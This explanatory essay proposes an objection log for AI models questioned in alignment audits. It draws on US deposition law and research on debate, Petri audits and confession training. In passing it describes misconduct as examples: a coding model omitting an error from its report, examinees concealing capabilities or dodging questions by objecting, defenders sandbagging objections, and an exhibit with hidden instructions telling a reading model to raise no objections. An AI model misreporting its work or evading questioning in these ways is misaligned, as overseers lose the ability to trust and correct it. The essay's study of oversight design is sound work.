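# Recording objections during AI questioning for later review by a scarce or weak judge

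## Questioning an AI system when no judge is present

AI developers and outside evaluators often question a model at length with nobody present to decide whether the questions are fair. Usually another model asks the questions, and a person or a third model reads all or part of the transcript afterwards. One way to deal with a faulty question is for the questioned side to state what is wrong with it, answer it anyway, and leave the objection on the record for someone to rule on later. American lawyers have done this in civil depositions for decades, but for AI systems it is still a proposal.

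Suppose a coding model's final report left out an error, and the questioner (a person or another model) asks the examinee (the AI system under questioning), "When did you decide to hide the error?" The question assumes the examinee hid the error, which nobody has established. It may have overlooked the error or taken it for a harmless warning.

The examinee could refuse to answer, but then the questioner learns nothing, and if the examinee did conceal the error, refusing helps keep it concealed. It could answer without comment, "after the second test run", but the transcript then appears to contain an admission of something nobody has shown. Or it could object and answer, "Objection, the question assumes an unproved fact. I dropped the error from the report after the second test run." The questioner still learns what happened and when, and a later reader knows that the examinee did not accept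 the word "hide". The stated reason for an objection, here "assumes an unproved fact", is called its ground. A question and its answer make one turn, and a turn with an objection attached is a flagged turn.

There is a real risk that a language model will answer a question without objecting to a false assumption built into it. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) reports that models have trouble rejecting such assumptions. Tests of this weakness don't always distinguish a reply that only rejects the assumption from one that rejects it and then gives a useful answer. The grading prompt in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) scores both as 1, because it gives 1 to any reply that challenges the false assumption, openly or by implication, and 0 to any reply that goes along with it.

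### Depositions

A deposition is the sworn questioning of a witness before trial and outside the courtroom. One side's lawyer asks the questions, usually with the witness's own lawyer present, and a court reporter records everything. Murphy (2026), in *Tools for Truth Against Deposition Obstructionism*, takes the purposes of a deposition from a 1993 federal ruling, *Hall v. Clifton Precision*: to get the facts out before trial, to give both sides the same information, and to record the testimony before memory fades or a lawyer's suggestions alter it. Oral depositions date from the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure of 1938. For centuries before that, a court officer put written questions to the witness with neither party in the room.

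At a trial, the judge rules on an objection immediately, often before the witness answers. No judge attends a deposition, so the lawyer objects, the witness usually answers anyway, and the testimony is taken subject to the objection. A judge can rule on the objection later if someone wants to use the answer. An objection also gives the questioner a chance to repair the question. Murphy cites a 1998 Nevada decision, *In re Stratosphere*, for examples of questions that a lawyer could fix by rephrasing them: those that are leading, ambiguous, compound, speculative or argumentative, or that assume facts not in evidence. "When did you decide to hide the error?" assumes that the examinee hid the error, and the questioner can repair it by asking whether the examinee left the error out, then when, then why.

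In the AI version, the examinee takes the role of the witness. It may object for itself, or a separate model or person, the defender, may object on its behalf, as a witness's lawyer does. The judge is whoever rules on the objections afterwards.

### Debate and cross-examination

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses the problem of the limited judge by proposing a way for a person to supervise AI systems more capable than any person. Two models answer the same question and take turns making short statements, then a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the paper's example, one debater recommends Alaska for a vacation and the other Bali. The first replies that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and the second that expedited service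 takes two weeks. The judge has to consider only the line of argument the debaters chose, rather than every argument about every destination. In an idealised version with perfect players, a judge limited to fast (polynomial-time) computation can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Without a debate, the same judge checking one proposed answer can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. The paper also reports a small experiment on handwritten digits, in which a classifier that saw six randomly chosen pixels got 59.4% right. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when an honest and a lying player took turns choosing the pixels.

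Barnes, Christiano and colleagues added cross-examination to debate because dishonest debaters were exploiting ambiguity. *Writeup*, their account of work at OpenAI in late 2019, describes debates between people over physics puzzles in which "the iceberg" meant the ice with its air bubble in one claim and the ice alone in the next. Cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from the moment it made a claim, which doesn't know how the debate has gone since. The judge sees none of the questioning, and spends no time on it, until a debater quotes an answer. In theory this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) use "cross-examination" for a simpler procedure. One side writes out every step of a computation, the other points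 to a single step it says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. For a circuit of about a million logic gates (2 to the power 20), the judge reads 23 bits: 20 to identify the disputed gate, one for its claimed output and two for its inputs. The theorems don't cover deposition objections, which challenge the question rather than the answer, because they take the question as given.

### Scarce judges and weak judges

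A scarce judge rules well but can read only a few turns, while a weak judge often rules wrongly even with unlimited time, like a layperson reading an argument between physicists. Barnes and colleagues included both limits in the target for their debates, which was for judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time in no more than 10 minutes.

When the judge is scarce, the problem is choosing what the judge should read. Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the human's verdicts, so that the human judges only some of the debates. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved that under their assumptions a fixed number of human judgements is enough to check a computation of any length. Both methods depend on the judgements being right, and giving a weak judge fewer turns to read leaves the judge's error rate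 unchanged.

Irving and colleagues list these remedies for weak judges: taking a majority vote among them, giving more weight to the better ones, training them, writing clearer instructions, or keeping certain questions away from judges who can't handle them. Several of these require extra judging time, which a scarce judge lacks. Replacing the human with a cheap model that reads everything may only trade scarcity for weakness. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate made human judges more accurate but gave weaker models no comparable gain in most settings.

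### A running example

Suppose a team questions a model in 500 sessions of 40 questions each. The figures are invented and chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Quantity | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Turns in all (500 sessions × 40 questions) | 20,000 |
| Faulty questions | 800 |
| Faulty questions flagged (sound objections) | 600 |
| Faulty questions never flagged | 200 |
| Meritless objections | 400 |
| Flagged turns in all (600 sound + 400 meritless) | 1,000 |
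| Turns the judge can read | 200 |

A meritless objection is one that a competent judge with enough time would reject. In an example with 20,000 turns, one question in 25 is faulty, the objecting side catches three-quarters of the faulty ones, and two in five objections are meritless. The judge has time to read 200 turns, which is 1% of all turns or a fifth of the flagged ones. If the team worries that its judge is weak and has three people vote on each turn, the same 200 readings cover only 66 turns.

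This scale is ordinary for automated testing. Petri is an open-source tool in which one model audits another. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, its default run has more than 170 scenarios of up to 30 turns each, or about 5,100 turns if every conversation reaches the limit. The example is about as large as four such runs.

The claims relevant to a case like this have very different kinds of support. It is settled practice in American civil litigation for lawyers to object, let the witness answer and leave the ruling for later. The results about PSPACE and the 23 bits are theorems about idealised debaters and judges. Researchers have tested debate on actual models and people, and have tested self-reporting and questioning for inconsistencies on models. An objection log, which records an AI examinee's objections to questions for a judge who reads only a fraction of them, is designed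 by analogy with the legal practice. Neither that practice nor the theorems provide evidence about how models would behave.

### Do existing protocols let the model object?

None of six prominent published protocols gives the questioned model a formal way to object to a question and get a ruling. A less prominent protocol may well have one, perhaps under another name.

The closest work in vocabulary is *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), which calls its two models the examiner and the examinee. The examiner tries to catch the examinee contradicting itself about a factual claim. Each question comes with an instruction to answer it, and after at most five rounds the examiner also acts as judge, declaring the claim correct or incorrect. This works well enough for its purpose, detecting over 70% of the false claims with a precision above 80%. A loaded premise can do little damage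 there, because the questions are about facts such as who the Greek god of marriage is. It could do more in *Cross-Examiner* (2025), where a program turns a model's explanation of its answer into follow-up questions and checks the replies against expected ones. The program asks only yes-or-no questions, because they are easier to evaluate. If it asked "Did you decide to hide the error before the tests ran?", the model would concede that it hid the error whether it answered yes or no.

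Barnes and colleagues' debate rules include an elaborate formal procedure for objections. A debater may object to any of the opponent's claims or to the structure of the argument, the opponent concedes or challenges the objection, and a challenged objection can become the subject of the next round. But the rules provide no similar way to object to a cross-examination question, which a copy of the debater answers in at most 200 characters. A reply such as "the claim is framed in the wrong way" counts as non-committal, and the other side may show it to the judge as a reason not to let the debater rely on that claim. The questioner should first try rephrasing the question, and may then present a continued refusal as evasion. This is sensible against a dishonest debater, but an honest one facing a question with a false premise would risk looking evasive for correctly rejecting the premise.

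Petri matters more in practice, because Anthropic has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic launched it in October 2025 and has since handed it over to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. An auditor model invents a scenario and plays the user, the target model responds, and a judge model scores the transcript afterwards. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the target gets no signal that an audit is under way, so it could hardly complain about how the audit is conducted. It can push back in conversation, but the auditor may then rewind to an earlier point and try another approach, and the target continues with no memory of the abandoned branch. The judge does see that branch. It also scores the audit itself, rating whether the auditor failed to carry out a valid scenario and how realistic the scenario looked. Petri therefore includes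 a review of the auditor's conduct, but the judge has to find any faults without the target flagging them.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) instructs the auditor to reply neutrally and realistically when the target asks for clarification, and not to escalate or steer. The auditor can therefore clear up an unclear question immediately if the target asks, but the instructions provide no way to lodge a separate complaint for anyone to rule on.

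The self-report in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) is the closest thing to an objection channel. After a model has answered, a system message prompts it to write a separate confession, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties, ambiguities or hard judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the average probability that the model broke its instructions and then failed to report it was 4.4%.

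An examinee could use the list of ambiguities to write that a question assumed something false. But it would do so after answering, when the questioner can no longer easily rephrase, and in a report about the model's own conduct. Nobody has to rule on what it wrote. The 4.4% figure doesn't apply to objections either. Almost all the misses came when the model was confused, either by ambiguous instructions or because it hadn't noticed its own mistake, and ambiguous questions are among those an examinee would need to object to.

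## Objecting and then answering

The deposition practice of objecting and then answering comes from Rule 30(c)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (*Rule 30. Depositions by Oral Examination*), which apply to civil cases in American federal courts. The court reporter notes the objection on the record and the questioning continues. The answer is "taken subject to any objection", so a judge can later exclude it. The procedure is the same whether the lawyer objects to the evidence, the other side's conduct or the court reporter's qualifications. The lawyer must state the objection briefly, without arguing or suggesting an answer.

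Murphy says that a lawyer who thinks a question is irrelevant should still let the witness answer and raise the point at a pretrial hearing or at trial.

### When a witness may refuse

Rule 30(c)(2) allows only three reasons for a lawyer to tell a witness not to answer. The first is to protect a privilege, such as the confidentiality of what a client told a lawyer. Gildin (1984) points out in *A Practical Guide to Taking and Defending Depositions* that a witness who answers such a question gives up the privilege, so a later ruling would come too late. The second is to enforce a limit the court has set, such as an order excluding a topic from the deposition. The third is to stop and ask a judge to end or limit the deposition.

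This list dates from 1993. Before then the courts disagreed, and Gildin cites some that excused witnesses from answering plainly irrelevant, ambiguous or repetitive questions. The committee that revised the rule explained that telling a witness not to answer can disrupt a deposition even more than objecting does. In 2000 it extended the restriction from the parties to anyone who might tell a witness not to answer.

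Under Rule 30(d)(3), the witness or either side can ask a judge at any point to end the deposition or restrict its scope or manner. The ground must be that the questioner is acting in bad faith or is unreasonably annoying, embarrassing or oppressing someone. If the person objecting demands it, the deposition stops for as long as it takes to get an order. Once a judge has ended the deposition, only the court hearing the case can order it to resume. Gildin cites courts that granted such requests because the questions were entirely irrelevant or kept returning to privileged matters. But a lawyer who asks and loses may have to pay the other side's expenses, including its legal fees.

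Some courts offer a faster route. In *Objections*, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allows lawyers to telephone a magistrate judge during a deposition. It tells them to do this rarely, and only after making every effort to settle the dispute themselves.

### Why the rule favours answering

The judge can exclude an answer if the objection to it turns out to be sound. But if the witness stays silent and the objection turns out to be meritless, someone has to bring the witness back, and by then the witness may have died, moved abroad or forgotten. The judge may also need the answer in order to rule on the objection. *The Origins of the Oral Deposition in the Federal Rules* (Siller, 2013) explains that, under the older practice of recording testimony for trial, the court would have no way of deciding whether to suppress testimony if the officer left out whatever a lawyer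 objected to.

The committee that drafted the 1938 rules considered putting someone with a judge's powers in the room, as Siller found in its papers. A draft it published in May 1936 let a party ask for a master, a court appointee who could rule on evidence during the deposition. One member suggested referring disputed questions immediately to a judge, as he understood New York lawyers did. Edson Sunderland, who drafted the discovery rules, called this "a great nuisance to the courts", and the chairman pointed out that judges would have to interrupt their trials. Sunderland then proposed a master with no power to exclude anything, just for appearances, and a colleague replied that such a master could only "sit there and look pleasant". The committee dropped the idea in October 1936. The courts had no standing staff for the job, the parties would have had to pay for a master, and some lawyers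 feared that masters would exclude too much. So American depositions have no judge largely because judges' time was scarce, and AI developers would have the same reason for leaving one out.

Postponing rulings saves the most work if most objections never need one. There seems to be no count of how many deposition objections get a ruling, but indirect evidence suggests that few do. For a 1932 book that the drafters relied on, George Ragland interviewed lawyers and judges in 14 American and Canadian jurisdictions. Siller reports that where the presiding officer couldn't rule, the lawyers argued over an objection and usually reached agreement. Either the questioner withdrew or reworded the question, or the other lawyer allowed an answer subject to the objection. Gildin advises questioners who don't expect to use an answer at trial to skip the argument and ask the witness to answer, in which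 case the objection never needs a ruling.

Lawyers' willingness to settle may not carry over to AI systems. Lawyers settle partly because going to court costs their clients money and annoys the judge. Two models arguing over a question have neither of these incentives unless their developer builds one in.

### Trials recorded in advance

In a deposition, the judge may never look at the objections. Ohio went further in the early 1970s and postponed every ruling in a trial until all the testimony was on tape. *Promise of Prerecorded Videotape Trials* (McCrystal, 1977) describes the first such trial, *McCall v. Clemens*, in which McCrystal was the judge. It ended on 18 November 1971 with a $9,600 verdict for a man injured by a car. According to Time's *TV Goes to Court*, the lawyers questioned the witnesses on camera without McCrystal, who then reviewed the recording in his chambers, where he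 had time to look up precedents. He cut the testimony he ruled out and the objections he overruled, and the jury watched the remaining two and a half hours of tape.

The county made this routine. Court Tech Bulletin's *Prerecorded Videotaped Trials* (2022), which reprints a 1990 report by the National Center for State Courts, describes how the judge limited the work. A technician logged the time of each objection on the tape. The judge watched each objection, along with a minute or two before it and a few minutes after, and could typically rule on all of them within an hour, even when the tapes ran for several hours. The original tape stayed intact, and during playback a court official blanked the picture and sound for passages marked in the log for removal.

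Ohio also reversed the usual order by letting lawyers object only after the witness had answered. According to the report, this eliminated many objections. A lawyer who has heard a harmless answer has little reason to object to the question. But the questioner has no chance to reword the question before the witness answers.

About 1,700 civil cases had been recorded since 1974, and at least 250 of them reached a jury. Many of the others presumably settled, so many objections may never have needed a ruling, though the report doesn't include how many tapes the judge had reviewed before those cases settled. The one-hour figure also comes from simple cases, mostly with two lawyers, at most six witnesses and less than $100,000 at stake.

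Marion County, Indiana, tried a variant in criminal cases. *Juror Response to Prerecorded Videotape Trials* (Robertson, 1979) reports that the witness answered before anyone objected, as in Ohio, but a judge sat in the room and ruled immediately. England's procedure is closer to Indiana's than to Ohio's. Section 28 of the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999 allows some vulnerable witnesses' cross-examination to be recorded before trial, but a judge follows the questioning live and can stop an improper question. The recording spares the witness a court appearance but doesn't save the judge any time.

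### A procedure for questioning a model

The deposition sequence could carry over to a model as follows, though nobody appears to have tested it.

1. Question: the questioner asks one question.
2. Optional objection: the examinee or its defender names a ground, such as "assumes an unproved fact". The questioner can reword the question or let it stand.
3. Answer: the examinee answers, correcting any premise it disputes.
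4. Tag: the software attaches the objection and its ground to the turn, with no view on whether the objection is sound.
5. Continue: the questioner moves on without waiting for a ruling.

In the running example, 19,000 of the 20,000 turns would have no objection. The other 1,000 would be tagged with one, but the examinee would still answer. If an objection instead excused the examinee from answering, the team would lose 1,000 answers, 400 of them to meritless objections. A judge who can read 200 turns could order at most 200 of those answers, so at least 800 would stay missing. An examinee with something to hide would also learn that it can avoid questions by objecting.

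Developers could copy Ohio and swap steps 2 and 3, but the order matters more for a language model than for a lawyer. A model writes each word based on the words before it, so an examinee that objects first will have its objection in context when it answers. That might help it avoid the false premise, but it might also lead it to write an answer that fits the objection.

Having the examinee make its own objections takes little extra work, since it only has to write another sentence. The examinee may also know what happened, so it can object that a premise is false as well as unproved. But if it misses the assumption in "When did you decide to hide the error?", it will answer the question as asked and won't object.

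A defender only has to check each question against the record. It can notice that nobody has established that the examinee hid the error, even if it doesn't know whether that's true. Using a defender takes an extra model call for every question, or 20,000 in the running example, and a defender that is a copy of the examinee may well overlook the same things. The defender could also coach the examinee through its objections, as lawyers sometimes coach witnesses. Software can prevent this in a way a deposition can't, by sending each objection to the questioner and the log but not to the examinee, though the examinee then gets no warning about the premise.

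Defenders may also have reasons not to object. Gildin notes that a lawyer sometimes skips a valid objection because the reworded question would draw out more information, or because objecting would show the questioner that the topic is productive. A defender trained to protect the examinee could learn to do the same. An independent defender, rewarded for accurate objections regardless of which side they help, seems better where the questions matter enough to justify using one.

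### Excluded answers and later answers

Ohio could keep excluded testimony from the jury, but not from the witness and lawyers, who had already heard it when they continued the questioning. The same problem is inherent in questioning a model, because each answer depends on the whole conversation so far, including any faulty question and the reply to it. If the examinee answers "When did you decide to hide the error?" at question 10, the word "hide" is still in its context at question 30, when the questioner asks what it usually does with failed tests. If a judge later excludes question 10 and its answer, the answer to question 30 doesn't change.

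A small share of faulty questions can affect a large share of the answers. In the running example, 600 of the 20,000 turns (3%) carry sound objections. If these fall at random, the chance that a turn has no such objection earlier in its session is 0.97 raised to the number of earlier turns, which averages 59% over the 40 positions in a session. The other 41%, about 8,300 answers, come after at least one question that a competent judge would reject. Many of them will be unaffected, since a loaded question about an error log shouldn't change an answer about file formats, but neither the objection nor the ruling would show which.

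Research on jurors gives little guidance here. According to Robertson, earlier studies concluded that including or deleting inadmissible testimony didn't influence jurors' responses. If that is right, such testimony may do less harm to a trial than lawyers fear. But jurors only evaluate testimony, while an examinee that has read a loaded question goes on to give more testimony.

### Restarting from a saved state

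A model's great advantage over a witness is that the team can restart it from a saved state. For a model that only converses, this mostly means reloading the transcript as it stood before the faulty question. The model then has no trace of that question or anything after it. Petri's auditor already rewinds conversations this way, though to try another approach rather than to carry out a ruling. The closest equivalent in Ohio was the judge's power to order lawyers to record testimony again if they had handled their objections improperly, but the witness would still remember the first attempt.

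Restarting lets the team measure the contamination directly. The team can run the rest of the session from the same point with the faulty question and with a corrected one, then compare the later answers. Each version needs several runs because a model's answers vary from run to run. If the two sets of later answers look alike, the team can exclude the one bad answer and keep the rest.

One argument for making the examinee answer immediately is that a witness's answer may be lost for good if the witness stays silent. This argument is weaker for a model, because the team can wait for a ruling and then ask again, as long as it keeps the saved state and the same version of the model. The shortage of rulings is a better reason to require an immediate answer, since most of the 1,000 flagged questions in the example will never get a ruling. The questioner also needs the answer to choose its next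 question.

Restarts create new turns that also need review. If the judge reads 200 flagged turns at random, about 120 will have sound objections. Restarting a 40-question session from a random point repeats 20.5 turns on average, so 120 restarts produce up to 2,460 new turns, about an eighth of the original work. That much extra questioning is manageable, but if one question in 25 is still faulty, the new turns contain more than 90 new faulty questions, and the judge has no readings left to check them.

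The team has to restart the questioner as well, or it will steer towards what the examinee said in the abandoned version. If the examinee has changed files or sent messages during the session, the team also needs a saved copy of the whole test environment, because reloading the transcript won't undo those actions. Restarts can also be abused, because a questioner could repeat a session until it gets a particular answer. Keeping every abandoned version on the record, as Ohio kept its original tapes, at least lets the judge see how many attempts there were.

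### What exceptions an AI version would need

Some answers cause harm as soon as someone reads them, such as working instructions for a dangerous pathogen or, more commonly, passwords and personal data. A judge who later excludes such an answer can't make its readers forget it. Former senator George Wharton Pepper, a member of the 1930s committee, raised a similar problem when he warned that a plaintiff could bring reporters to a deposition and ruin someone's reputation through the questions alone, with no redress afterwards. Privilege is the closest existing exception to answering despite an objection, since there too the answer itself does the harm.

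An AI version would therefore have to let the examinee withhold a harmful answer, record that it did so, and save its state in case the judge later wants the answer. Saving the state makes this exception less burdensome than it is in law. The main drawback is that an examinee could conceal its abilities by invoking the exception every time, and a team testing whether a model can help with weapons needs the answers it would withhold. For those sessions, the team could have the software send the answer to a sealed file that only a cleared judge can open. The team would then have to store dangerous material securely and find a judge qualified to read it.

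Limits set in advance are easier. Just as a court can put a topic out of bounds, the team can tell both sides before the session that the examinee won't discuss, say, real customers' records. These limits will be wrong in places. If they are too broad, they will block legitimate questions in all 500 sessions, and if they are vague, the two sides will argue about what they cover.

The right to stop and ask for a judge is harder to copy. It would be useful when a questioner gets stuck repeating itself or keeps pressing for material the examinee has properly withheld. But the legal version works because a judge is available to decide and the loser may have to pay. If each examinee could stop its session once, the judge could face 500 requests with time to read only 200 turns. A team could allow stops only on a few listed grounds and have a cheap model decide them provisionally, but some of those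 decisions would be wrong. The team could also end the session when the examinee asks for a judge and keep the transcript up to then, but a model could then avoid further questions by asking for one.

Questioning models would also require an exception that Rule 30 doesn't have, for questions likely to influence all the later answers. The questioner could put such a question to a copy of the examinee, much as Barnes and colleagues' debaters questioned copies of their opponents. The answer would go on the record without entering the original examinee's context. Each such question requires an extra run, and the questioner can follow it up only with the copy. Somebody also has to notice in advance that a question is likely to have this effect, and in the running example the objecting side misses a quarter of the faulty questions.

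## Which objections are lost if not made at once

Under Rule 32(d)(3) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who says nothing at a deposition loses some objections and keeps others. The U.S. Court of International Trade's *Rule 32. Using Depositions in Court Proceedings* uses the same wording. A lawyer who doesn't object during the deposition to the form of a question, the oath or a party's conduct waives that objection and can't raise it later. The lawyer can still object at trial that testimony is irrelevant or that the witness isn't competent to give it, unless an earlier objection would have let someone correct the problem.

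Both halves of the rule depend on whether the questioner could have cured the problem on the spot. Massachusetts *Civil Procedure Rule 32* makes this explicit by applying waiver to errors that might be "obviated, removed, or cured if promptly presented".

### What a questioner can cure

Hunt (1998), in *In re Stratosphere Corp. Securities Litigation*, found it hard to imagine how restating an irrelevant question could cure it, because a relevant version would ask for different information. The flaws that Hunt tells lawyers to object to immediately can be fixed by rewording, and it is easy to write questions with those flaws for the coding model whose report left out an error.

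"You left the error out because the deadline was close, didn't you?" is leading, since it suggests its own answer. The questioner can instead ask why the report doesn't mention the error. "Did you check it before you finished?" is ambiguous until the questioner names the file and the step. "Did you see the error and decide to leave it out?" is compound, because "no" could deny either half, and the questioner should split it. Lawyers don't always fix a question when told what is wrong with it. In *Otis v. Demarasse*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin, a lawyer asked what was wrong with the form of a question, was told "You asked two questions", and started an argument about it.

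The question about when the examinee decided to hide the error assumes an unproved fact. "What would the user have done if you had reported the error?" calls for speculation, and the questioner can instead ask what the examinee expected at the time. "How can you call that an honest report?" is argumentative, and the questioner can instead ask what the report says about the failed test. Hunt also lists questions that call for a narration, but a team questioning a model can probably ignore that objection, since there is no jury to protect from stray remarks and the questioner often wants a long account.

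Competence is more confusing, because the word covers both mental capacity and personal knowledge. Kosieradzki (2019), in *Stopping Deposition Obstruction*, explains that an objection to a witness's mental capacity can wait, since further questions can't supply the missing capacity. An objection that the witness hasn't been shown to have personal knowledge must be made at once, because a few more questions might show it. If the questioner asks a model what a reviewer thought of its report, the defender should object immediately that the model may never have seen the review, but a complaint that the model is too weak to describe its own past behaviour can wait.

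A questioner can't fix a flawed question without knowing what is wrong with it. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepts "I object to the form of the question" with no ground stated, but lets the questioner ask for the ground. If the questioner doesn't ask, the objection still counts. An automated questioner may not ask, so an objection to one of its questions should always state the ground.

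### Why silence costs the objection

The main reason some objections are lost if not made at once is that the other side could have fixed the problem if told in time. The Supreme Court gave this reason in *Doane v. Glenn* (1874), where one side waited until the trial was in progress to object to defects in a deposition that the other side could have removed by retaking it. Justice Swayne ruled that the objecting side should have raised the defects at the deposition or by a motion before the trial began. He thought the rule was no hardship because it required only "proper frankness".

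The other reason is to stop lawyers from staying silent about an error they have noticed and objecting only if the case goes against them. The US Supreme Court calls this "sandbagging" in *Puckett v. United States* (2009).

In the running example, suppose a quarter of the answers to the 800 faulty questions make the examinee look bad. If the defender could wait until all 500 sessions were over, it would sandbag by objecting only to the 200 questions that produced those answers. Each objection would be sound, but a judge who upheld them all would remove the 200 damaging answers and keep 600 answers to equally faulty questions. Waiver prevents this by making the defender object before it knows the answer. Ohio's practice of objecting after the answer gives up part of that protection.

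### Errors too serious to leave

Courts make exceptions to waiver. James Puckett pleaded guilty to armed bank robbery after the government agreed to support a reduction that would have lowered the bottom of his sentencing range from 262 months to 188. Before he was sentenced, he helped defraud the Postal Service, and the government then opposed the reduction. His lawyer never objected that the government had broken its agreement.

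An American appeal court can still correct an error that nobody objected to at the time, under what is called plain-error review. The defendant must not have given up the objection deliberately, the error must be obvious, and it must have affected the outcome. Even then, the court should correct the error only if it seriously harms the fairness, integrity or public reputation of the proceedings. In Puckett v. United States, the government admitted breaking its plea agreement to support a reduced sentence, but Puckett still lost because he couldn't show that the breach had changed his sentence. The sentencing judge had said that such reductions were almost unknown for people who commit another crime before sentencing.

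This is a rule for criminal appeals. The Court there says that a side "forfeits" an objection by not raising it in time and "waives" it only by giving it up on purpose. Rule 32 doesn't make this distinction.

A judge of AI questioning could follow similar steps when an answer matters and the question behind it has an obvious flaw that nobody flagged. An appeal court has to estimate whether an error changed the outcome, but a team with a saved state can test this directly. However, the judge has to come across the faulty question first. If all 200 readings in the running example go to flagged turns, the judge will see none of the 200 faulty questions that nobody flagged.

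### Deadlines for questioning a model

The table applies the curability test to AI questioning. The last four rows list flaws specific to models. Their deadlines are proposed by analogy, and nobody appears to have tested them. "Never waived" means that anyone can raise the flaw at any time, though the judge need not exclude the answer.

| Flaw | When to object | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading | At once | The questioner can ask the same thing openly |
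| Ambiguous | At once | The questioner can name the file, time or event |
| Compound | At once | The questioner can split the question |
| Assumes an unproved fact | At once | The questioner can first ask whether it is true |
| Calls for speculation | At once | The questioner can ask what the examinee knew or expected |
| Argumentative | At once | The questioner can drop the argument and ask for the facts |
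| Nothing shows that the examinee knows about the subject | At once | The questioner can ask how it knows |
| Irrelevant | May wait | Rewording doesn't help |
| Examinee incapable of answering reliably | May wait | Rewording doesn't help |
| False claim about an earlier turn | At once if the examinee still has that turn in its context; otherwise may wait | The questioner can quote the real turn, and the transcript settles any later dispute |
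| Forged document | May wait until someone discovers the forgery; never waived if the questioner knew of it | A questioner who knows of the forgery needs no warning |
| Hidden instructions in an exhibit | Never waived | The instructions may stop the examinee from objecting |
| Exhausted context window | Never waived | The examinee may not know what it has lost |

The deadline for objecting to an undiscovered forgery follows another part of Rule 32. A lawyer who learns late that the officer in charge of a deposition was disqualified can still object, but must do so promptly after finding out or after reasonable diligence would have revealed it. The same deadline applies to mistakes in the transcript. But an alignment audit with a tool such as Petri depends on made-up scenarios, so a forged email is a flaw there only if someone later treats the answers as evidence about real events.

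Rule 32 has no category of objections that can never be waived. AI questioning needs one for hidden instructions, because they can disable the objection procedure itself. For example, a log file given to the examinee as an exhibit might contain an instruction for any model reading it to agree with the questioner and raise no objections. If the examinee obeyed, the transcript would contain no flags.

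A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so in a 40-question session with long exhibits the software may have to drop or summarise the early turns. If the questioner then says "You told me at question 3 that you saw the error", the software can check this but the examinee can't. The software should also record which turns it dropped and when.

### When the team can ask again

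Being able to restart a model from a saved state weakens the main argument for waiver, because the questioner can still correct a question months later. Swayne's deadline similarly let a side object until the trial began, while the other side could still retake the deposition. By the same reasoning, a team could accept late objections to form for as long as it keeps the saved state. If an objection is sound, the team could restart the model from that state and ask a corrected question.

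Asking the corrected question at the end of the session is a poor substitute for objecting at once, because the examinee's earlier answers will still be in its context and can steer later ones. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studies this effect, and its results suggest that it can come from model internals that differ between models, releases and system prompts, so a team can't assume that the effect is small for its own examinee.

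Restarting doesn't stop anyone from saving up objections, and it can make the tactic more effective. Suppose 30% of answers to the 200 unflagged faulty questions damage the examinee, and rewording the questions wouldn't change that rate. If the defender objects late to the 60 damaging answers and new answers replace them, only about 18 damaging answers will remain, although the examinee's behavior hasn't changed. The team can avoid this by keeping both answers on the record, or by rerunning every faulty question of the same kind, including those whose answers the defender liked.

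The argument for waiver applies in full when the question can't be asked again under the same conditions. An agent working on a live system may have sent emails or changed customers' records since the question. Some questions concern a passing event, such as what an error console shows at that moment. A person who took part in the session will remember it. A provider may have withdrawn the model version. In these cases, the objecting side should have to object to flaws of form immediately or lose those objections, as at a deposition.

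### Flaws the examinee doesn't notice

In American criminal procedure, a defendant forfeits a claim by not raising it when there was "an opportunity to object", as Criminal Legal News explains in *Rehaif Error Doesn't Automatically Require Reversal*. The two defendants in that case had forfeited their claim even though it relied on a Supreme Court decision that came after their convictions. It seems unfair to penalise an examinee for staying silent about a flaw it couldn't see. Whether a model has a real opportunity to object depends on how often it notices faulty questions, and most of the evidence concerns false presuppositions, which are false assumptions built into a question.

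*LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, from May 2025, tested three models on 1,104 German questions that each falsely placed a politician at a rival party's conference. Each model answered every question three times. GPT-4o rejected the false premise in 84% of its answers, Llama-3-8B in 16% and Mistral-7B in 2%. (The paper's text gives 50% for Llama, but its tables show that about half of Llama's answers accepted the premise.) These models are now outdated, but plausible falsehoods may remain harder to catch, and a questioner's false premise will usually be plausible. GPT-4o rejected 94% of the premises about unlikely activities, such as karaoke, but 74% of those about likely ones, such as giving a speech.

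Later models did better but were still unreliable. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested models available in December 2025 on about 13,000 claims. They worded each claim at five strengths, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. Models that reason before answering failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims overall, and 37–70% at the strongest wording. A demand for an article goes well beyond a loaded question, so the higher range probably overstates the problem for an examinee. The researchers also read 240 answers in which two of the models had supported a false claim, and found doubt expressed in the reasoning behind 57% of them. A model that expresses doubt in its reasoning might object if it had a separate place to do so.

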